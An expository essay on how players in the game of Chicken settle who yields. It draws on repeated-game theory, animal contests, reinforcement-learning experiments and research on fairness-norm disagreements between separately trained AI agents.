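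The general argument assumes that, in the long run, a reasoner can infer nothing about the other's move from its own. This can fail if one reasoner is much more powerful. In the post's version of matching pennies, one player wants the coins to differ and the other can predict its choice. The predictable player learns to show heads nearly every time, because it expects a match whatever it does and prefers a match on heads to one on tails, even though both players randomise in the game's only equilibrium. In Chicken, the same imbalance would do less harm to the conclusion. The predictable player would learn that going Straight makes the other swerve, and the pair would end up in fixed roles, which are a correlated equilibrium.

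A commenter asks whether the assumption provably holds in any interesting case, such as two perfectly symmetric players. It may not hold for such players in Chicken. If two identical reasoners always make the same move, each can infer the other's move from its own with certainty. Each then expects 0 from swerving and −4 from going Straight, so both swerve every time, but mutual swerving is not a correlated equilibrium.

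## Settling who yields without communication

Without a mediator or a traffic light, two players can use only the game and their past play to settle who yields. This is hardest for identical agents meeting for the first time. If both follow the same deterministic rule, they always make the same move, as two fictitious-play learners with the same initial beliefs do, so they need private randomness to make different moves.

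### Using the first difference to assign roles

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied this problem for players with identical preferences. When a phone call is cut off, for example, one person should ring back and the other should wait, and neither minds who does which. Each can choose at random until one rings and the other waits. They can then use that outcome as a precedent to coordinate from then on.

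Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, objects that the precedent is ambiguous. Once the players have chosen different actions, they could keep their roles or swap them, and either rule works only if both use it. Suppose they play twice, and each player gets 1 point whenever their actions differ. If both follow the same rule, each expects 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.25 points. (The paper prints 1.5, which doesn't fit its own probabilities.) If one keeps and the other swaps, each expects 0.75. Nothing favours either rule. If the players each pick one by tossing a coin, they expect 1 point, the same as if they ignored the first round.

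When the players' interests conflict, choosing between the two rules is easier because they affect play before the split differently. If the players keep their roles, which Bhaskar calls the "bourgeois" rule, whoever wins first keeps winning, so both try hard to win first. If they swap roles, which Bhaskar calls the "egalitarian" rule, winning first matters much less. These rules resemble Nowak's HOLD and SWAP strategies.

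Bhaskar finds that, over two rounds, swapping roles gives a higher payoff than keeping them in every symmetric two-action game whose pure equilibria favour different players, including Chicken. With the payoffs 1, 0, −2 and −4 and no discounting, players who will keep their first-round roles swerve only 20% of the time in the first round and expect a total of −3.33 each. Players who will swap both swerve in the first round, because winning it would mean losing the second, and they expect −0.67 each. Ignoring the first round's result gives −1.33, which is worse than swapping but better than keeping roles.

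### Fighting over permanent roles

The cost of fighting over roles is even clearer when the game has no final round. Suppose that δ = 0.9 and that the first split fixes the roles for ever. Until then, both players swerve with the same probability x in every round. Let V be a player's average payoff, looking ahead from any round before the split. If both swerve, each gets 0 now and faces the same situation again. If they crash, each gets −4 first, with a weight of 0.1. A player's expected averages are then

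- for Swerve: x × 0.9V + (1 − x) × (−2)
- for Straight: x × 1 + (1 − x) × (−0.4 + 0.9V).

In a symmetric equilibrium with randomisation, the expected payoffs from swerving and going straight must both equal V. The only solution with x between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.063 and V ≈ −1.987. Each player swerves about 6% of the time, so each round has an 88% chance of a crash until one player swerves and the other goes straight. On average, they crash more than seven times before that happens. Each player is barely better off than if it had agreed to yield for ever. They would lose only a third as much if they ignored history and played the single-round game's mixed equilibrium in every round.

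Because the winner will average a payoff of 1 and the loser −2, each player holds out until the expected losses from further crashes cancel almost everything it could gain by winning.

More patience doesn't help. At δ = 0.99, the players expect about 75 crashes before the split, and each still averages almost exactly −2. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, prove a related result for games in which players earn something only by choosing different roles. Patient players mind each round of delay less, but if the roles are unequal, they also hold out longer, so the loss compared with the best symmetric equilibrium doesn't disappear, however patient they become.

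### When the first split starts turn-taking

Suppose instead that the loser of the first split wins the next round, and the players alternate from then on. At δ = 0.9, the first winner averages −0.42 and the first loser −0.58, as calculated earlier. The difference is 0.16 instead of 3, so winning the first split gives a player little advantage.

With these payoffs, neither player wants a split. Two players who always swerve average 0, while a player who goes Straight starts a sequence worth only −0.42 to it. Mutual swerving is therefore the symmetric equilibrium under this rule whenever δ is at least 1/2. The prospect of turn-taking is enough to keep both players swerving, so they never need to take turns.

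If T is 3 instead of 1, taking turns is better than swerving together, so the players do want to separate. The table compares the two games at δ = 0.9:

| Payoff for winning (T) | What the first split starts | Chance that each swerves before it | Expected crashes before it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Fixed roles | 6% | 7.4 | −1.99 |
| **1** | Turn-taking | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | Fixed roles | 4% | 12.4 | −1.99 |
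| **3** | Turn-taking | 58% | 0.4 | 0.32 |

Raising T makes players worse at settling permanent roles because each has more to gain from being the one who doesn't yield. If they are willing to take turns, they first choose different actions after about two rounds on average.

Patient players still have to agree on which sequence to follow. Bhaskar shows for Battle of the Sexes that when δ is at most 1/2, the best rule is for the player who wins the first split to yield in every later round. When δ is above 1/2, infinitely many sequences give the winner and loser of the first split exactly equal payoffs, so the players can no longer use payoffs to choose one.

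Kuzmics and colleagues suggest two ways to choose among them. One is to give the next win to whoever has earned less. For very patient players, this produces the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins Row, Column, Column, Row, Column, Row, Row, Column. At δ = 0.9 in the original game, it reduces the difference between the two positions from 0.16 to less than 0.001. But no machine with finitely many internal states can generate the sequence, and each player would have to trust the other to think of it. The other is to choose the simplest rule that shares the wins equally, which is plain rotation.

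In laboratory experiments with two and three players, Kuzmics and colleagues found that participants almost always reached nearly equal payoffs by rotating. Before the first split, participants chose their actions in roughly equal proportions, as people would if they expected to share the wins. Mutual yielding can be an attractive alternative in Chicken, but in these games two players who chose the same role got nothing.

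*Coordination on egalitarian networks from asymmetric relations* (Tsvetkova and Buskens, 2013) tested Chicken itself, with participants who chose their partners and could treat each one differently. They could reach equality by alternating within a pair, or by always yielding to one partner and always winning against another. Alternating was much more likely. Together with Rapoport's finding that most pairs quickly began taking turns, this suggests that people readily treat a first win as a reason to yield next time.

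### Differences that don't affect the payoffs

Players can avoid the initial randomisation if they can already tell each other apart. For example, two drivers who meet on a road wide enough for only one can decide who waits by who arrived first. Arriving first doesn't change what either driver gains by going ahead or loses in a crash. Game theorists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry.

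Maynard Smith's best-known example is ownership. Two animals value a territory equally and fight equally well, but one was there first. Under the ownership rule, an animal plays Hawk (Straight) when it is the owner and Dove (Swerve) when it is the intruder. If every animal in a population follows this rule and is the owner half the time, each averages −1/2, as with a traffic light. A mutant that always goes Straight wins as the owner but crashes as the intruder, and averages −1.5. One that always swerves averages −1. The rule can therefore resist both mutants, even though ownership is unrelated to strength or need.

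The opposite rule, in which owners always give way to intruders, is just as stable on these payoffs, though biologists consider it less plausible, partly because the territory would keep changing hands. An uncorrelated asymmetry thus makes coordination possible without determining which side should yield. Two drivers will crash if one expects the first arrival to go ahead, the other expects uphill traffic to have priority, and each rule favours the driver who uses it.

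When the same two players meet repeatedly, it also matters how often the difference between them changes which one goes first. If the player with the lower serial number always goes first, the roles are fixed. If priority goes to whoever arrives first and each player is equally likely to do so, the wins even out over time. At δ = 0.9, arriving first today is then worth an average of −0.35 and arriving second −0.65. This gap is larger than under strict alternation but a tenth of what it would be with permanent roles. Players who can influence their arrival time may still race each other to the road, which moves some of the conflict to an earlier stage.

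### Learning who is stronger

Most animals differ in strength, and this affects the payoffs. In the model by Grewal and colleagues, two Doves share a resource worth 1, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight. The chance of winning a fight rises linearly with the difference in fighting ability.

Suppose the winner of a fight is unharmed and the loser's injuries reduce its payoff by 2. An animal that wins with probability p then expects p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 from fighting. Two equal animals each expect −1/2, which is less than the 0 they would get by retreating, so they are playing Chicken. But if one animal wins more than two-thirds of fights, it does better by fighting than by retreating even when the other fights back. Hawk is then its best choice whatever the other does, and the weaker animal's best response is Dove, so the game has only one equilibrium.

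The animals still have to find out which of them is stronger. Size is an unreliable guide, since animals can raise their hair or feathers to look larger. Red deer stags compare their strength by roaring at each other, but this is exhausting, and a stag can test its rival's top rate only by roaring at a similar rate. If the same animals will meet many times, a few real fights may be worthwhile. Grewal and colleagues point out that an animal that wrongly accepts a subordinate role could lose the resources from this and every later encounter.

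A few fights can be enough to settle who yields. An animal that starts by considering every value of p equally likely should estimate its chance of winning as 2/3 after one win, which makes another fight break even. After two wins and no losses, its estimate is 3/4 and it expects to gain 0.25 from another fight. Its opponent expects to lose 1.25 and should retreat. These early results remain useful only if fighting ability is fairly stable. A stag that wins at the start of the breeding season may be much weaker after several weeks of guarding females with little chance to eat.

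A fight between animals has a winner, so it can break the symmetry even when both chose the same action. Players in the usual Chicken matrix cannot settle roles this way, because both get −4 in a crash and neither learns anything that distinguishes them.

### Reasoning from similarity

Another argument relies on the players being alike, whereas all of the methods above look for a difference between them. If two players are in the same position and both know that they reason the same way, each can conclude that the other will choose whatever strategy it chooses. Each should then choose the strategy that gives the best result when both use it.

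Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, turn this into a method for solving symmetric games, which they call co-action equilibrium. If both players swerve with probability x, each expects

x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P.

In Chicken, always swerving (x = 1) gives the highest value when 2R ≥ T + S. This condition holds when T = 1, so players who reason this way should always swerve, even in a single round. When T = 3, they should swerve 90% of the time. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.05, much more than the −1.2 from the mixed equilibrium but less than patient players would get by taking turns.

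Anatol Rapoport had made a similar case for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1966, and Douglas Hofstadter did so independently in 1983. Ken Binmore replied that they considered only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing, which turns two individual decisions into one collective decision. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that their players can randomise, so every outcome remains possible. This only partly answers the objection, because neither player may consider using a different probability from the other's. When both swerve with certainty, either could still gain 1 by going Straight alone.

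The disagreement is about whether a player who goes Straight would be the only one to do so. Two copies of a deterministic program with identical inputs will make the same choice, so one cannot go Straight while the other swerves. If two people know only that they are both rational, concluding that they will reason their way to the same strategy requires an extra assumption.

Even partial similarity between the players is enough to justify swerving in Chicken. Suppose there is a probability s that the other player's choice matches mine because we reason alike, and otherwise it doesn't depend on my choice. Swerving is hardest to justify if the other player swerves whenever it isn't matching me. Going Straight then has an expected payoff of −4s + (1 − s), or 1 − 5s, while swerving has a payoff of 0, so swerving is better when s is above 1/5. If the −4 for both going Straight and the −2 for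 swerving alone trade places, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, and s may have to be as high as 1/2. The argument is stronger in Chicken because both players going Straight gives me the worst payoff in the game.

Sasidevan and Sinha cite an experiment in which about half of choices in one-shot Chicken were cooperative, and suggest that this kind of reasoning may explain some of that cooperation. The mixed equilibrium also predicts some cooperation, so a rate of 50% cannot show why people cooperated. For repeated games, Sasidevan and Sinha propose grouping players by their past actions and assuming similarity only within each group. Once two players have acted differently, they would no longer assume that they will choose alike.

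### Do simple learners discover turn-taking?

People often take turns without being told to, but simple learners seem to have difficulty doing so. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested Q-learners in the Honey-Jar Game, in which bear cubs compete for one jar of honey. Each cub starts two steps from the jar, and each round, all cubs simultaneously move forward or stay where they are. An episode ends when at least one cub reaches the jar. A cub that arrives alone receives 100, and the others receive nothing. If all the cubs arrive together, none of them receives anything. In groups of three or more, if some but not all cubs arrive together, each of those that arrived gets a small fixed share.

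The cubs share the honey best by taking turns over successive episodes. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that common measures of fairness cannot detect turn-taking, because they compare totals and ignore the order of wins. Two agents that choose at random, without learning anything, score 0.97 out of 1 for fairness and 0.82 for efficiency.

The paper's main alternative measure examines the winners in every run of n consecutive episodes, where n is the number of agents, and deducts points for ties. Perfect rotation scores 1. With two agents, a player that wins every time produces a score of 0.25. The Q-learners in this table could see everyone's position and remembered who had won the previous episode:

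| Number of agents | Random choices | Q-learners | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.486 | 0.322 | 34% |
| **3** | 0.359 | 0.142 | 60% |
| **5** | 0.243 | 0.062 | 74% |
| **8** | 0.147 | 0.047 | 68% |
| **10** | 0.111 | 0.048 | 57% |

The learners took turns less well than agents choosing at random, in groups of every size. Their scores rose early in training, while they explored a lot, and then fell as exploration declined. Yet with five agents, the smallest total payoff was 96% of the largest, which would usually suggest that they were sharing well.

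Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the delay between letting another agent win and getting a turn to win. If the Q-learners estimate payoffs only up to the end of an episode, as is common in games of this type, they have no reason to give up a win now for one in a later episode. The experiments also used only one set of learning parameters. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, did about as badly in the one three-agent setting where the researchers tried it.

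The game only partly resembles Chicken. With two agents, each does best by winning alone, as in Chicken. But a collision gives both a payoff of 0, the same as yielding, so an agent loses nothing by always heading for the jar, unlike a player in Chicken. With three or more agents, some ties give a higher payoff than staying back. The agents can also watch each other approach before they commit, whereas players in the matrix game choose simultaneously.

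The results are therefore poor evidence about how often Q-learners would crash in Chicken. But they fit the rarity of alternation among Kimbrough and Lu's Q-learners, which remembered the last round and valued future payoffs. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which people played a related two-player game. They took turns substantially more often when they could see each other moving toward a destination than when both had to choose at once.

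### When designers have different ideas of fairness

In a symmetric game, the obvious way to be fair is to give both players the same average payoff. If the payoffs are asymmetric, fairness can mean several things. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) illustrates this with an asymmetric version of Chicken. Taking turns gives the first player an average payoff of 1.75 and the second 0.5. For equal averages, the second player would have to win twelve rounds for every seven the first wins. Both patterns can be equilibria of the repeated game, and both can reasonably be called fair.

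An agent that follows one of these patterns can do very badly against an agent that follows the other. Clifton is concerned about AI systems trained by separate teams. Each team may teach its agents to cooperate and punish defectors, and test them successfully against one another. Agents from different teams may still crash repeatedly when they meet.

Two agents can crash even when each follows a rule that treats the players impartially. Suppose the usual matrix is changed so that winning is worth 3 to Row but still only 1 to Column. The total is highest if Row wins every round, which gives Row 3 and Column −2 each time. The most equal outcome is mutual swerving, at 0 each. If Row's designer aims for the highest total and Column's for equality, Row goes Straight and Column treats this as defection. If Column then retaliates and Row persists, they crash. If the designers' principles were swapped,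 both agents would swerve and the disagreement would do no harm.

Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. They describe each idea of fairness by a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by how good they are for the players together. Their simplest test is an asymmetric Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The players receive payoffs of 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the highest total payoff, Stravinsky gives the most equal payoffs, and alternating between them gives the largest product of the players' average payoffs.

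An earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, reports what happened when agents played this game repeatedly. One type of agent resembled tit-for-tat. It cooperated according to a given welfare function and punished deviations that it detected. The table gives average payoffs per round over 40 training runs:

| Agents' training | Aim | Player 1 | Player 2 |
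|---|---|---|---|
| **Together** | Both: highest total | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| **Together** | Both: equality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Separately** | Both: highest total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| **Separately** | Both: equality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Separately** | One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Separate training did little harm when the agents had the same aim, but agents with different aims failed completely. LOLA learners had no explicit welfare function, yet different training runs still settled on different patterns. Partners trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34, compared with 1.30 and 0.70 for partners from separate runs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained LOLA learners still cooperated, because mutual cooperation was the only fair outcome they could have settled on.

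As a remedy, *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* proposes agents that accept several norms. If the partner is following a different norm on the agent's list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only if no norm on the list explains the partner's behavior. In a more complicated game, where agents collected coins on a grid, agents without this change had punished partners who were following an impartial norm. With the change, agents in the concert game failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

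Accepting more norms makes an agent easier to exploit, however. An agent that accepts either the highest total or equality will end up with equality whenever its partner accepts nothing else. The working draft measured the consequences with agents that announced their lists before playing and chose at random among the norms they shared:

| | Player 2 accepts both norms | Player 2 insists on equality |
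|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts both norms** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on the highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs have the order T > R > S > P for both players, so choosing how flexible to make an agent is another game of Chicken, as choosing a learning algorithm was in several earlier examples. Flexibility makes an agreement possible, but each designer would prefer the other's agent to be the flexible one. In the mixed equilibrium, each designer accepts both norms with probability 2/3, and one pair in nine gets nothing.

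In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges doubts that more intelligent agents would solve this problem by themselves. To agree on a norm, they would need a way of choosing among norms, and each way would again favour one side. They may also have already committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit them. Torges accepts that many agents might be reasonable enough to find principles that both sides can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

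Developers can instead make the agreement themselves before their agents meet. They could settle on compatible reward structures and training environments, or build one system together. If this is too hard to arrange, Clifton suggests they could at least agree on how their agents will bargain when the stakes are highest. Torges argues that developers can agree more easily than their future systems could, because the developers know less about which arrangement would favour them. While they cannot tell who will benefit, each cares more about avoiding a crash than about who yields. A developer who already expects to be on the stronger side has less reason to put avoiding a crash first.
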